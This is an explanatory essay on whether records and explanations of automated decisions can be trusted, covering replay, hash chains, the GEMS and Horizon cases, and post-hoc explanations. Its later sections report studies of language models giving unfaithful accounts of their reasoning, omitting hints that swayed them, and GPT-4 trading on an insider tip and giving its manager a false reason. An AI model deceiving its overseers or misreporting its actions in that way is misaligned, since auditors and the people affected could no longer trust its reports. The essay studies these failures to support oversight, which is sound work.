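- The task, the starting state, the code and the settings are the same as before.
- The steps that run again always give the same result from the same inputs.
- The record contains every outside response that affected the agent, including the order of events.
- The software checks that a request matches the original, and comes at the same point, before it returns a stored response.

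These conditions are easy to break by accident. If the program in step 5 reads the date from the computer's clock, the replay will set a new deadline. The agency must also block the program from sending Ana a second letter.

Protecting people's privacy can also leave the record incomplete. The testing tool in *Chronicle* (2026) removes sensitive values from a recording before saving it. That suits software testing, but an agency that removed Ana's income from the recording could not run step 3 again.

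The method's main weakness is that it does not test the stored steps. Replaying Ana's case cannot show whether the model misread her lease or would refuse her again. If every step were a model output, the replay would only read back the record and would always succeed. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore also measures how often the model takes the same action again. The paper reports exact repetition from a model that ran locally with a fixed seed and handled one request at a time, so an agency with its own model may be able to test more of the steps.

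### What the records in current research allow

Ren and colleagues apply a simple test to the research on trading agents: can a reviewer reconstruct a single decision from the records alone? They look for five elements:

- inputs with the time at which each became available
- the agent's stated reasoning
- a link between each order and the intention behind it
- the version and configuration of the model
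- any human intervention

None of the reviewed studies records all five items, and the most complete ones record three. For example, Alpha Arena, a contest in which models traded with real money, recorded the inputs, the reasoning and the links to orders. The stated reasoning is the least reliable of the five, since agents sometimes give false accounts of their own actions.

In an invented example, an agent reads a falsified headline about the chipmaker NVIDIA on Day 1 and stores the belief that the company's outlook is good. It buys shares on Day 3 and Day 5, and by Day 9 the shares have lost value. If the record held only three of the five elements, a reviewer might see the agent's argument on Day 3 and its order on Day 5, but not the stored belief that connects them or the human approval that released the order. Ren and colleagues want auditors to replay a sample of decisions and be able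 to explain from the records why any replay gives a different result.

The survey covers published research, and trading firms may keep better records than researchers do. Its classifications are provisional because the reviewers could read only abstracts or summaries of some studies.

Two systems from 2026 come closer to passing such a test. Chernov (2026), in *Brain API*, presents software that receives a request, rules out the options that would break a policy and picks the highest-ranked option that remains. It records the options, the reasons for rejecting them and the choice. Chernov compared these records with the log of an ordinary admission controller, which accepts or rejects one proposal at a time, and asked which of six auditor questions each could answer:

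| Question | Brain API record | Admission log |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system admit the request? | Yes | Yes |
| Which option did it use? | Yes | No |
| What else did it consider? | Yes | No |
| Why did it reject each rejected option? | Yes | Yes |
| Was a permitted alternative available? | Yes | No |
| Can an auditor re-derive the decision? | Yes | No |

The average was 6.0 answers against 2.0, and Chernov re-derived 10 of 10 decisions from the records. But Chernov did this by taking the recorded policy results and picking the top-ranked option among those that had passed, so the check would still have succeeded if the software had wrongly ruled out a permitted option. The comparison is also uneven, because an admission controller never receives alternatives to log. Chernov designed the system, chose the questions and tested very few cases, so the result shows little more than that such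 a record is feasible.

*Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) reports a more demanding replay, again by developers testing their own system. QuantHarness uses an agent to develop trading strategies. Its replay runs the validation and the simulated trading again, but uses a stored model judgement for the step between them. The replay succeeded for all 44 runs when the developers organised the files by stage and linked them, and for none when the same files were in no particular order. A language model had to find the evidence with a limited number of searches. A patient human might have done better, but an agency with millions of decisions could not give each one that much attention.

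### What a match proves

A successful replay shows that the record accounts for the result, but it is weaker evidence that the software used the recorded inputs if other inputs would give the same result. Ana's refusal would be the same with an income of 2,400, 3,000 or 9,000, so the match does little to confirm that the software used 2,400. Her colleague's award of 100 a month fits only an income of 1,800, so a match there is much better evidence that the software used that figure.

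Neither match shows that the result was right. As Khatchadourian writes, "A constant wrong answer has perfect agreement." The agency can help locate a fault by replaying the decision with one input changed at a time, but it still needs outside evidence of the correct input, such as Ana's payslip.

If a replay fails, the agency could still correct Ana's award by recomputing it from her payslip and the published rule. Correction would be harder if a language model had judged whether her excuse for a late application was good enough. No formula gives the right answer to that question, and a second answer from the model would be no more authoritative than the first, so an official would have to consider the excuse and decide.

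## Whether the record itself can be trusted

Replaying a decision, or reading its record closely, helps only if the record is true, the property Brandes calls fidelity. Ana's record could fail in three ways:

- Somebody alters it later. A manager changes the logged times so that a two-second click looks like a ten-minute review.
- Nobody makes it. The software notifies the housing office of Ana's debt without logging the notice.
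- It is false from the start. The software logs "file reviewed" whenever an official clicks, even if the official never opened the file.

The income of 2,400 is a borderline case because the record accurately shows the figure the software used, but that figure is not what Ana earned.

Cryptography offers good ways to detect alteration. It helps much less with missing entries and hardly at all with false ones.

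### Hash chains

A hash function turns a record of any length into a short, fixed-length code called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters. Changing a single digit of the record gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same hash. In a hash chain, each entry's hash is computed from the new record and the previous hash, so it also depends on every earlier record.

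In a toy hash chain, the starting value is 1. Each entry's hash is the remainder after multiplying the previous hash by 3, adding the figure in the entry and dividing by 97.

| Entry | Figure | Hash | Hash if the income were 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2,400 | 75 | 39 |
| Award | 0 | 31 | 20 |
| Debt | 400 | 8 | 72 |
| Penalty | 40 | 64 | 62 |

If a clerk changes the income to 1,200 and leaves the stored hashes alone, an auditor who recalculates the chain gets 39 instead of the 75 in the log. In this toy example, a change to 2,497 would go undetected because it also gives 75, but with a real hash function, such a match is practically impossible to find.

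The chain makes a log tamper-evident, so an auditor can detect a change, but it does not prevent the clerk from making one. The mismatch also does not reveal the original figure, so the agency needs a backup to restore it.

A clerk who controls the whole log can also recalculate every later hash. The hashes then become 39, 20, 72, 62, with no mismatch. Deleting the last entry, the penalty, is even easier and leaves a chain that ends at 8. To catch either change, somebody outside the agency has to hold the original log's last hash, 64, as a checkpoint. The checkpoint protects only the entries it covers, so an agency that deposits a hash once a month has up to a month to rewrite an entry unnoticed.

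### Merkle trees and commitments

To check that a hash chain contains her record, Ana would need a long run of other entries, many about other people. A Merkle tree avoids this. The agency hashes each record, combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until a single hash, called the root, remains. It publishes the root.

Suppose there are four records, A to D, and A is Ana's. The agency combines the hashes of A and B into AB, those of C and D into CD, and finally AB and CD into the root. To prove that the tree contains Ana's record, it gives her the hash of B and the hash CD. She hashes her record, combines the result with the hash of B to get AB, combines that with CD, and compares the result with the published root. Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof, so a proof for a million records needs about 20 hashes (2^20 is 1,048,576).

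If the agency cannot give Ana such a proof, she has discovered that a record is missing. But she can only ask for the proof if she knows a decision was made.

Hashes can also commit an agency to a rule before the agency applies it. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey, Barocas and colleagues, 2017) proposes that agencies do this by publishing cryptographic commitments. The agency adds a long random number to the text of its rule, hashes the two together and publishes the hash before it makes any decisions. If a court later asks for the rule, the agency produces the text and the random number, and anyone can check that they give the published hash, so the agency cannot substitute a different rule. The random number prevents outsiders from discovering the rule early by hashing guesses at its text, such as versions with different income limits, until one matches.

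Kroll and colleagues combine commitments with zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The agency commits to its rule and to each person's inputs and result, then proves that the rule turns those inputs into that result. This would suit a tax authority that has to keep secret how it chooses returns to audit.

For Ana, the whole procedure would succeed and she would still get nothing, because an income of 2,400 does lead to a refusal under the rule. A commitment exposes an agency that changes its rule and denies it, but not a wrong income or an income limit that a programmer mistyped before the agency committed to the rule.

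### An audit trail in software

Ojewale and colleagues describe a three-layer design for building a hash-chained audit trail for a language model, and have released a small working version.

The capture layer is a set of small programs, called emitters, attached to the tools that developers already use. An emitter sends an event to the trail when somebody registers a dataset, trains or tests a model, releases it or changes its settings. Software cannot capture a committee's reasons for approving a release, so people enter approvals, waivers of normal controls and formal attestations through a separate tool, with fields for the responsible person, the reason and the scope.

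The store layer adds each event to a file that is meant to be append-only. Each event contains a time, identifiers for the model and dataset, the details, and a SHA-256 hash of those fields and the previous event's hash. In the use layer, an auditor can select the events for one model and put them in order. A verification program recalculates the hash chain and reports how many events it checked and where it found the first mismatch.

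To limit the personal data in the trail, the working version logs hashes of requests to the model and its replies instead of their full text. Someone correcting a decision can use a hash to confirm that a saved letter is the one the model wrote, but cannot recover the letter from the hash if nobody saved it.

A hash chain alone cannot show that nobody has altered or truncated the trail, because a person who controls the file can shorten or rewrite it. Ojewale and colleagues' claim that the verification program can confirm this is therefore too strong when the trail has no other protection. Their wider design allows for digital signatures and for depositing hashes with an outside timestamping service. An institution that expects a dispute would want at least the deposit. They have not yet studied whether auditors who use such a trail find more errors.

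### What a log cannot show about itself

Even with an outside checkpoint, a log covers only the events that somebody entered. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a log written only by the audited party cannot show that it is complete.

The example is a firm whose AI agent may email documents to outsiders, but only if a person has approved the email first. Imagine two possible histories of the same month:

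- The agent sends two emails, both approved, and logs both.
- The agent sends the same two emails and a third that nobody approved. It logs only the first two.

The log is identical in both histories, so an auditor who reads only the log has to reach the same verdict in both. "Every email had approval" would be wrong in the second history, and "some email lacked approval" would be wrong in the first. The auditor can safely conclude only that the log does not show whether every email had approval. Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints do not change this, because they protect the entries the firm submitted, and the third email has no entry.

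The proof assumes that the firm may leave actions out of the log but never invents them. This assumption favours the firm, and a log from a firm that also invents entries would be even weaker evidence. Disproving the firm's claim is easier than supporting it. A single email sent by the agent is enough to disprove it if the email appears in the records of a mail server run by another team and a complete list of approvals has none for it.

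Zhao worked through the case using invented records and did not test the method. The paper does cite an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log kept by an agent's own software. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, whereas a log kept outside the software revealed all 28.

Financial auditors have long checked separately whether recorded events happened and whether every event was recorded. To check the second, they start from outside sources, such as third-party confirmations, and trace them into the books. Ana's agency could do the same by comparing its log of notices with the notices that the housing office received. If the housing office has a notice that isn't in the log, the log is missing an entry. The comparison works only if the housing office kept its own copies, which are another store of personal data to protect.

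The techniques compare as follows:

| Technique | Record altered later | Record never made | Record false from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain alone | Detected, unless somebody recalculates the later hashes or cuts off the end | Not detected | Not detected |
| Hash chain with an outside checkpoint | Detected for entries before the checkpoint | Not detected | Not detected |
| Merkle tree with a published root | Detected for entries under that root | Detected if the person affected asks for a proof | Not detected |
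| Commitment published in advance | Detected for the committed rule or data | Not detected | Detected only if the result does not follow from the committed rule and inputs |
| Record kept by somebody else | Detected if the two disagree | Detected if the other record covers the event | Detected if the other record is right about the same fact |

### How staff respond to record-keeping

There is little evidence on how often people falsify or avoid records about automated systems. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, asked 100 people who build, manage or use such systems what happened when their organisations introduced record-keeping. Fifty-eight reported changes, and 50 of them called the changes positive. Some respondents mentioned better compliance and efficiency, and one said staff had become more serious about documenting relevant matters.

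Twenty-three respondents reported that employees had tried to evade or resist record-keeping. The reasons were not always dishonest, and one respondent blamed poor computer skills. In the most worrying comment, a respondent described colleagues who made "mass changes to information" to meet their performance targets, then reversed the changes after the audit. A database that stores only current values would keep no trace of this. An append-only log of edits would contain both sets of changes as long as staff could not bypass it, but no log would help if they had entered false figures from the start.

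Staff have more reason to do this when managers use the records to judge them. An official who confirms a hundred refusals an hour, for example, will not want the log to show how little time each one took. Forty-seven respondents said their organisations used records to monitor or improve staff performance.

The survey can't show how common any of this is. The participants were volunteers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and they qualified by reporting their own experience with algorithmic systems. Most had five years' experience or less. They described their colleagues' behaviour, which they may not have seen in full. The comment about changes before audits came from one person.

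### Software independence

Election officials find this problem particularly hard because a secret ballot prevents them from asking each voter afterwards whether the record is right. The cryptographer Ron Rivest and John Wack of the standards institute NIST proposed a test for voting systems in *On the Notion of "Software Independence" in Voting Systems* (2006). A system is software-independent if an undetected change or error in its software cannot cause an undetectable change or error in the outcome of an election.

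The software can be wrong under this definition, as long as other evidence could reveal the error. A touch-screen machine that stores votes only in its memory doesn't meet the definition, because a recount would use the same possibly faulty data. A system that scans paper ballots marked by voters does, because officials can count the paper by hand.

Rivest and Wack also define strong software independence, which requires that officials can correct a wrong outcome without rerunning the election. To do this, officials need enough evidence to work out the right result. An incomplete set of ballots might prove that the count was wrong without showing who won.

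Nothing in the test guarantees that anyone will compare the two records. In Humboldt County, California, volunteers did.

### The missing ballots in Humboldt County

Humboldt County scanned its ballots for the election of 4 November 2008 and added up the votes with GEMS, a program from Premier Election Solutions. A volunteer group, the Humboldt County Election Transparency Project, then ran the paper ballots through a separate scanner and counted them with different software. *We Scanned More Ballots than were in the Official Results* (Trachtenberg, 2008), written by the developer of that software, reported that the official count was missing 197 ballots from one precinct.

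Debra Bowen, California's Secretary of State, reported on her investigation to the federal Election Assistance Commission in March 2009. According to *SOS report* (Greenson, 2009), a local newspaper's account of her findings, a programming error sometimes removed the first batch of ballots, known as Deck 0, from the results. County staff had compared the number of paper ballots with the totals twice, on the day they scanned the postal ballots and again on election day. Both checks were correct, because the batch disappeared only days later.

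The audit log in GEMS was little help and had all three kinds of failure:

- It had no entries for deleted batches. County officials had deleted 26 batches during the election, and none of the deletions appeared in the log.
- Some entries had false dates. A status report for a batch entered on 3 November was dated 25 November.
- An operator could erase the entire log. One Californian official did so by accident while trying to print it for a public records request.

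A hash chain with an outside checkpoint would have revealed the erasure but not the deleted ballots, because GEMS never logged the deletions. It would also have preserved the wrong dates.

The paper ballots allowed the county to correct the result. Government Technology's *California Secretary of State Investigating "Deck Zero" Voting Machine Error* reports that the missing ballots affected only the initial results. Officials could have counted the missing batch and recomputed the total even if nobody had ever found the programming error. The correction did not change any winner. Bowen's report warned that the loss could have been larger, since it depended only on how many ballots the county had scanned as Deck 0.

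The missing log entries were a bigger obstacle to finding the causes. The volunteers also found a batch of 57 ballots that the county had counted twice. According to *New error found in county election results*, a press report on local congressman Mike Thompson's website, the county's registrar, Carolyn Crnich, suggested that a worker might have tried to delete this batch and the software had deleted Deck 0 instead. Trachtenberg thought it more likely that a worker had scanned the batch twice by mistake. A log of deletions could probably have shown which explanation was right.

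Premier disputed part of the blame. Its spokesman told Greenson that the company had known about the error since 2004 and had emailed customers instructions for avoiding it. Two other counties had added the instructions to their procedures, but Humboldt's former elections manager had received the email and not passed it on. The company accepted that counties should stop using this version, and California later withdrew its approval.

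### Post Office Horizon

In Britain, the Post Office and the courts believed an accounting system called Horizon over the people who used it. The technology company Fujitsu built and ran Horizon, which the Post Office introduced in its branches from 1999. Subpostmasters, who run branches as independent businesses, entered their sales and counted their cash, and Horizon calculated how much money the branch should have. If the branch had less, the Post Office generally demanded that the subpostmaster pay the difference.

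Horizon's figure could be wrong. In 2015, the screen froze at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, while someone was recording the arrival of £8,000 in cash. Each further press of the enter key recorded the same £8,000 again. After four entries, Horizon showed £32,000 and the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. Ana's agency made much the same mistake when it loaded one payroll file twice, but Ana had a payslip to check the record against. Horizon had replaced the paper accounts subpostmasters once used to balance their books, and it gave them little access to the data they needed to trace an error.

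The false figures led to more false records. Subpostmasters had to declare that their accounts balanced before they could start a new accounting period, and some who could not find or repay the missing money signed accounts they knew were wrong. The Post Office then prosecuted them for false accounting. It accused Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch, of stealing £36,000, and she pleaded guilty to false accounting after it agreed to drop the theft charge. According to the Law Gazette, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon.

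The Post Office also repeatedly denied that anybody outside a branch could change its accounts. In December 2019, in a civil case brought by more than 500 subpostmasters, the High Court judge Peter Fraser found that Fujitsu's staff could insert, edit and delete transactions remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and that some inserted transactions could look like the subpostmaster's own. He also found that errors in Horizon could cause false shortfalls in branch accounts.

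### The presumption that computers work

Subpostmasters also faced a legal presumption that the computer was working correctly. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sets out its history. From 1984, a prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on a computer's output had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the output. The Law Commission, the government's adviser on law reform, recommended abolishing this requirement in 1997. Since 2000, courts have applied the presumption unless there is evidence to the contrary. Once a defendant produces such evidence, the prosecution has to prove that the computer was reliable.

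Subpostmasters struggled to obtain that evidence because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the fault reports and detailed transaction data. At Seema Misra's trial in 2010, her lawyers argued that they had not received the material they needed to test Horizon. The trial went ahead, and the jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000.

Thimbleby, in *Law reform driven by understanding computers*, criticises the presumption that computers work correctly as naive but acknowledges that it speeds up litigation. The Ministry of Justice points out that many prosecutions now include computer evidence, among them large numbers of driving cases, and that the 1984 wording could today extend to text messages. If prosecutors had to prove that every phone worked, trials would become slower and more expensive, but not necessarily fairer.

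### Quashed convictions and fixed payments

In April 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and upheld three. The prosecution in the 39 cases had depended on Horizon, with no independent evidence that any money was missing. The court found that Horizon's reliability had not been essential to the other three. The court's approach resembles the test for voting systems because it considered what evidence remained once the software's records were in doubt.

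Appeals had to proceed one person at a time. In May 2024, Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, which quashed the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland if they met conditions about the type of offence, its date and the use of Horizon at the branch. The Act left out cases that the Court of Appeal had already decided. Scotland passed a similar law. Parliament quashed the convictions without establishing in each case whether money had been missing, and ministers accepted that this might clear some guilty people.

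A person whose conviction has been quashed can take a fixed payment of £600,000 or ask for an individual assessment, which may give more. These claimants must sign a statement that they did not commit the offence. Subpostmasters who were never convicted, but whom the Post Office wrongly held responsible for shortfalls, can take a fixed £75,000 under separate schemes or ask for an assessment. Fixed payments spare claimants from reconstructing old accounts, but £75,000 may be far too little for someone who lost a business and a home.

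### Reform of the presumption in 2026

In response to Horizon, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on the presumption between January and April 2025. It suggested that new rules should cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or a fraud detector's output, but not evidence that a device merely records, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. The boundary is not obvious, because a breathalyser also uses software to calculate its result.

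Computer Weekly reports that the BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, told the ministry that the presumption was increasingly unfit for use. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* cites a more recent fault in the court service's own software, which made evidence disappear or seem lost.

In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti, Lord Arbuthnot and Lord Beamish proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill. It would have required prosecutors to reasonably demonstrate that the relevant hardware and software were reliable, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), a transcript of House of Lords proceedings. *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), a briefing from the law reform charity JUSTICE, presents the amendment as a safeguard against another Horizon scandal.

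Chakrabarti brought a redrafted version to the debate of 10 March, and the Liberal Democrats supported it, according to Parallel Parliament. The Conservative Lord Keen agreed that the presumption had to go and complained that the government had had almost a year to consider the responses to its consultation. Another peer objected that a plan to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts handle cases, left in place the "absurdity" of treating computer evidence as reliable.

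The UK Parliament published the resulting Act on 8 May 2026, probably without the amendment. Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports that the minister Lord Stockwood promised to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion". The promise doesn't specify what the new rule would be or when it would apply.

A new rule might not help a defendant whose prosecutor hides known faults, because the court might accept evidence of reliability that omits those faults.

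## How records differ from explanations

People rarely see the record of a decision about them, even when the record is accurate. A rejected loan applicant usually gets an explanation instead, which the lender writes or generates from what it knows about the decision. Even an accurate explanation may not let the applicant find a mistake in the decision.

Suppose Omar applies for a loan. The lender's program gives one point for every 1,000 of annual income, deducts five points for each missed payment in the past two years, and accepts anyone with at least 30 points. Omar earns 38,000. A credit agency reports two missed payments, so he scores 28 and the program refuses him. The missed payments belong to another man with the same name. With the correct file, Omar would have scored 38 and got the loan.

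Four documents could describe this refusal:

- The decision record lists an income of 38,000 from the application form, two missed payments from the credit agency's report of 1 March, version 7 of the program, a score of 28, and a refusal at 14:05 on 3 March.
- A factor list gives the effect of each input: "Missed payments: −10 points. Income: −2 points."
- A counterfactual describes a change that would have altered the result: "With 2,000 more income you would have been accepted."
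- A written reason reads, "Your income is too low for this loan."

| | Record | Factor list | Counterfactual | Written reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When does the lender make it? | During the decision | Usually afterwards | During the decision or afterwards | Usually afterwards |
| Who or what produces it? | The program that decides | Separate software | Separate software | An employee, a template or a language model |
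| Who uses it? | Reviewers and auditors | Developers, sometimes applicants | The applicant | The applicant |
| How can someone check it? | Compare it with outside evidence, or replay the decision | Repeat the method on the same model | Enter the changed income in the same model | Compare it with the record |
| Can someone recompute the result from it? | Yes, with the correct inputs and the stored rule | Only if the rule is very simple | No | No |

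Omar can recompute the result from his factor list by removing the deduction, which gives 28 + 10 = 38. This works only because each missed payment subtracts five points whatever his income. If the model's inputs affected one another, he could not recompute the result just by removing the deduction.

The counterfactual is true, since 40 − 10 = 30, but it would lead Omar to ask for a pay rise when he should be calling the credit agency. Other errors would show up differently:

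| Error | Record | Factor list | Counterfactual | Written reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The missed payments are someone else's | Visible, with their source | Omar may suspect it | Hidden | Hidden |
| Omar earns 48,000, not 38,000 | Visible | Omar may suspect it | Visible if it states the recorded income | Omar may suspect it |
| The cut-off should be 25 points | Visible to someone who has the lender's policy | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
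| The model marks applicants down for their race | Race may appear as an input, but its effect does not | Visible if the method gives race some weight | Visible if the suggested change includes race | Hidden |

Explanations have the advantage in the last row. A record of one decision shows the model's input and output, but somebody still has to test the model to learn how the two are connected.

### Why explanations of one decision disagree

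Factor lists and counterfactuals usually come from post-hoc methods, which are used after a decision to study how the model's output depends on its inputs. One common method, LIME, varies Omar's data slightly and fits a simple formula to the resulting scores. SHAP compares him with a reference group and divides the difference in score among the inputs. Counterfactual methods look for changes to his data that would reverse the decision. These methods work even on models too complex for anyone to read, and the lender can use them without publishing its model.

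The methods involve choices that affect the answer, even with a rule as simple as this lender's. With SHAP, for example, the lender has to choose the reference group:

| Reference group | Average income | Missed payments | Average score | Effect of Omar's income | Effect of his missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with clean files | 40,000 | 0 | 40 | −2 | −10 |
| Applicants with two missed payments | 50,000 | 2 | 40 | −12 | 0 |

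Both lists correctly account for the 12-point difference between Omar and the group's average. If he saw the first list, he would probably notice the missed payments and object to them. The second list gives him no reason to think about them.

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this effect with a toy dataset and then looked for similar problems in standard ones. They applied four explanation methods to one model's prediction about one person, using 12 inputs. One version of SHAP gave the first input a large influence, while a counterfactual method called DiCE ranked the ninth input highest. On a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person.

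Explanations also depend on the choice of model. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94 per cent of their predictions, but their explanations could differ even where the predictions matched. On the credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another. The explanations of a breast cancer classifier with 96 per cent accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same classifier trained on random labels. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites more recent evidence that models with similar accuracy can produce substantially different explanations.

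Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complex model generally has no single true reason for a decision, so nobody can establish which of several reasonable explanations is correct. A lender that expects a complaint can choose the explanation that is hardest to contest. Bordt and colleagues accept that explanation methods help developers find faults in their own models, because developers have no reason to mislead themselves. They argue that an outside examiner who can query the model should ignore the explanations and test the model directly.

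Omar cannot query the model, so this advice is of little use to him. A plain list of the inputs would help him more. His bank statements can show whether he missed two payments, but people can argue about how much those payments contributed to his score.

### Counterfactuals and the model behind them

*Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed counterfactuals as explanations that people could use without understanding the model. In its example, a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. These explanations are meant to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. Without an explanation, a person who suspects an error may have to check tens of thousands of items of personal data without knowing which ones mattered.

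To find a counterfactual, a program searches for altered data x′ that gets the desired score y′ while staying close to the person's real data x. It minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the model's score and d measures the distance between the two sets of data. The program raises the weight λ until the score is close enough to the target. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by the amount that input typically varies between people, then adding the results.

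Suppose income typically varies by 8,000 and missed payments by one. Raising Omar's income by 2,000 has a distance of 2,000/8,000 = 0.25, and removing one missed payment has a distance of 1. Either change would get him the loan, but the program picks income because it is closer by this measure, so his explanation leaves out the false entry. Wachter and colleagues recognise that a single counterfactual may concern data that is correct while other data matters more to the applicant, and they recommend giving people several. "With one missed payment instead of two you would have been accepted" would have alerted Omar to the error at once. But if there are a hundred counterfactuals, as on the German credit data, the lender still decides which ones he sees.

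Their tests also show how a counterfactual can expose discrimination. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. The first counterfactuals contained nonsensical values, such as fractions for race. After they restricted race to the two values in the data and adjusted the distance measure, one counterfactual showed that a student would have had an average predicted grade with an exam score of 33.5 and if they had been white. The model was therefore using race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that a model ignores race, because it describes only some of the things a decision depends on. Wachter and colleagues think statistics on many decisions are a better way to find systematic bias.

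"Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box" presents counterfactuals as a way to avoid opening the model, but computing them still requires the model that made the decision. The paper says an institution must either compute the counterfactuals when it decides or archive a copy of the model, and a footnote calls for "audit logs" of the model's state at the time. Suppose the lender has since released version 8, which deducts only three points for each missed payment. Omar now scores 38 − 6 = 32, and the program would accept him. A lender with only version 8 cannot compute what would have reversed version 7's refusal.

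### Language models' accounts of themselves

A lender can ask a language model why it made a decision, but the reply is more generated text and may have little to do with how the model reached the decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that such explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection. Asking for an explanation can also affect the decision, and the same model may give a different one when asked again.

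Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) compares a model's description of a calculation with the calculation itself. The researchers traced activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path approximated the answer while another worked out the last digit, and the model combined them to get 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the standard school method of carrying the 1. The researchers suggest that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from human-written text but had to develop its own way of doing it.

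In the same work, when given a hint about the answer to a hard problem, Claude sometimes worked backwards from the hint and invented steps that led to that answer. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, its stated steps matched its internal activity. The method captures only part of the computation and takes hours of human effort even for prompts of a few dozen words, so an agency could not use it to check each decision.

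An easier test requires only the model's inputs and outputs. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) illustrates it with a sentence about Jordan, who stays late to finish a colleague's report. The tester adds the word "secretly" to the sentence. If the model's judgement of Jordan changes, its explanation should mention the secrecy.

Researchers have applied this idea on a large scale by adding hints to exam questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. When a hint had influenced the answer, the written reasoning acknowledged it only 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

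Young tested 12 open models on 498 multiple-choice questions, using similar hints that all pointed to a wrong answer. Some hints attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, and others presented it as the model's own earlier choice. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the answer in a written hint. As judged by another model, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases. The rate ranged across models from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged hints about their own earlier answers least often, at 35.5 per cent.

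The exact acknowledgement rates depend heavily on the method. A second way of judging the same cases gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8 per cent, almost twice the earlier figure, which Young attributes partly to more explicit hints and a looser definition of acknowledgement. Nobody checked the judges against human ratings. Still, every model left out some of the hints that had changed its answers.

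Young also searched the models' working notes and their final answers to users for keywords showing a mention of the hint. The search found one in about 87.5 per cent of the notes but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Keywords are a crude measure, but a gap this large matters for record-keeping because a lender that stores only the final answer may discard the only text in which the model mentioned what influenced it.

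A model's reasoning notes also deserve caution. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) plants false reasoning in these notes, such as an instruction to leave Einstein out of an answer because pseudo-scientific groups have misused his name. It then tests whether the model admits why Einstein is missing.

Some stated reasons for a decision contradict the input, so anyone who has kept the input can refute them by reading it. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small open models to choose between short profiles, mostly of films and people, and to name a fact missing from one they had rejected. In about 32 per cent of the specific complaints, the "missing" fact was in the profile.

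Rastogi then supplied the fact in cases where it really was missing. With four options, this changed three models' choices more often than an irrelevant sentence of similar length did. The difference was unclear for three other models, and for the first three when there were six options. In the six-option test, an irrelevant sentence also had more effect on the profile the model had named than on one it had not mentioned. These results are weak evidence that the stated reason sometimes affected the choice.

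Larger models may explain their decisions more accurately. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had ten open models classify film reviews and pairs of sentences, then edit each text just enough to reverse their own verdict. They fed the edited texts back to the models to check whether the verdict changed. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. When a model was asked to identify the key evidence first, its edits looked more like what human annotators would have changed, but they reversed the verdict less often. An explanation can therefore become more convincing but less accurate. Young found no strong link between model size and honesty about hints, so an institution can't assume that a bigger model will explain its decisions more accurately.

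The most serious example comes from the survey of trading agents by Ren and colleagues. In an experiment called *Strategic Deception*, researchers had GPT-4 play a trader under pressure and gave it an insider tip. In most runs the model traded on the tip, and it usually hid this by giving its manager a false reason. Even the strongest instruction against illegal trading did not quite eliminate such trades. An auditor who relied on the model's explanation to its manager would have accepted the false reason. The messages the model received and the order it placed would at least have shown that it had the tip before it traded.

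### Reasons supplied afterwards

American courts have long distrusted official reasons that appear only after a decision. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, had relied on principles of fairness developed by the courts to stop a utility company's managers from converting shares they had bought during its reorganisation. The Supreme Court found that those principles did not support the order and refused to uphold it on grounds the commission had not used. Brandes explains that courts judge an agency's order by the reasons the agency relied on, as shown in the record.

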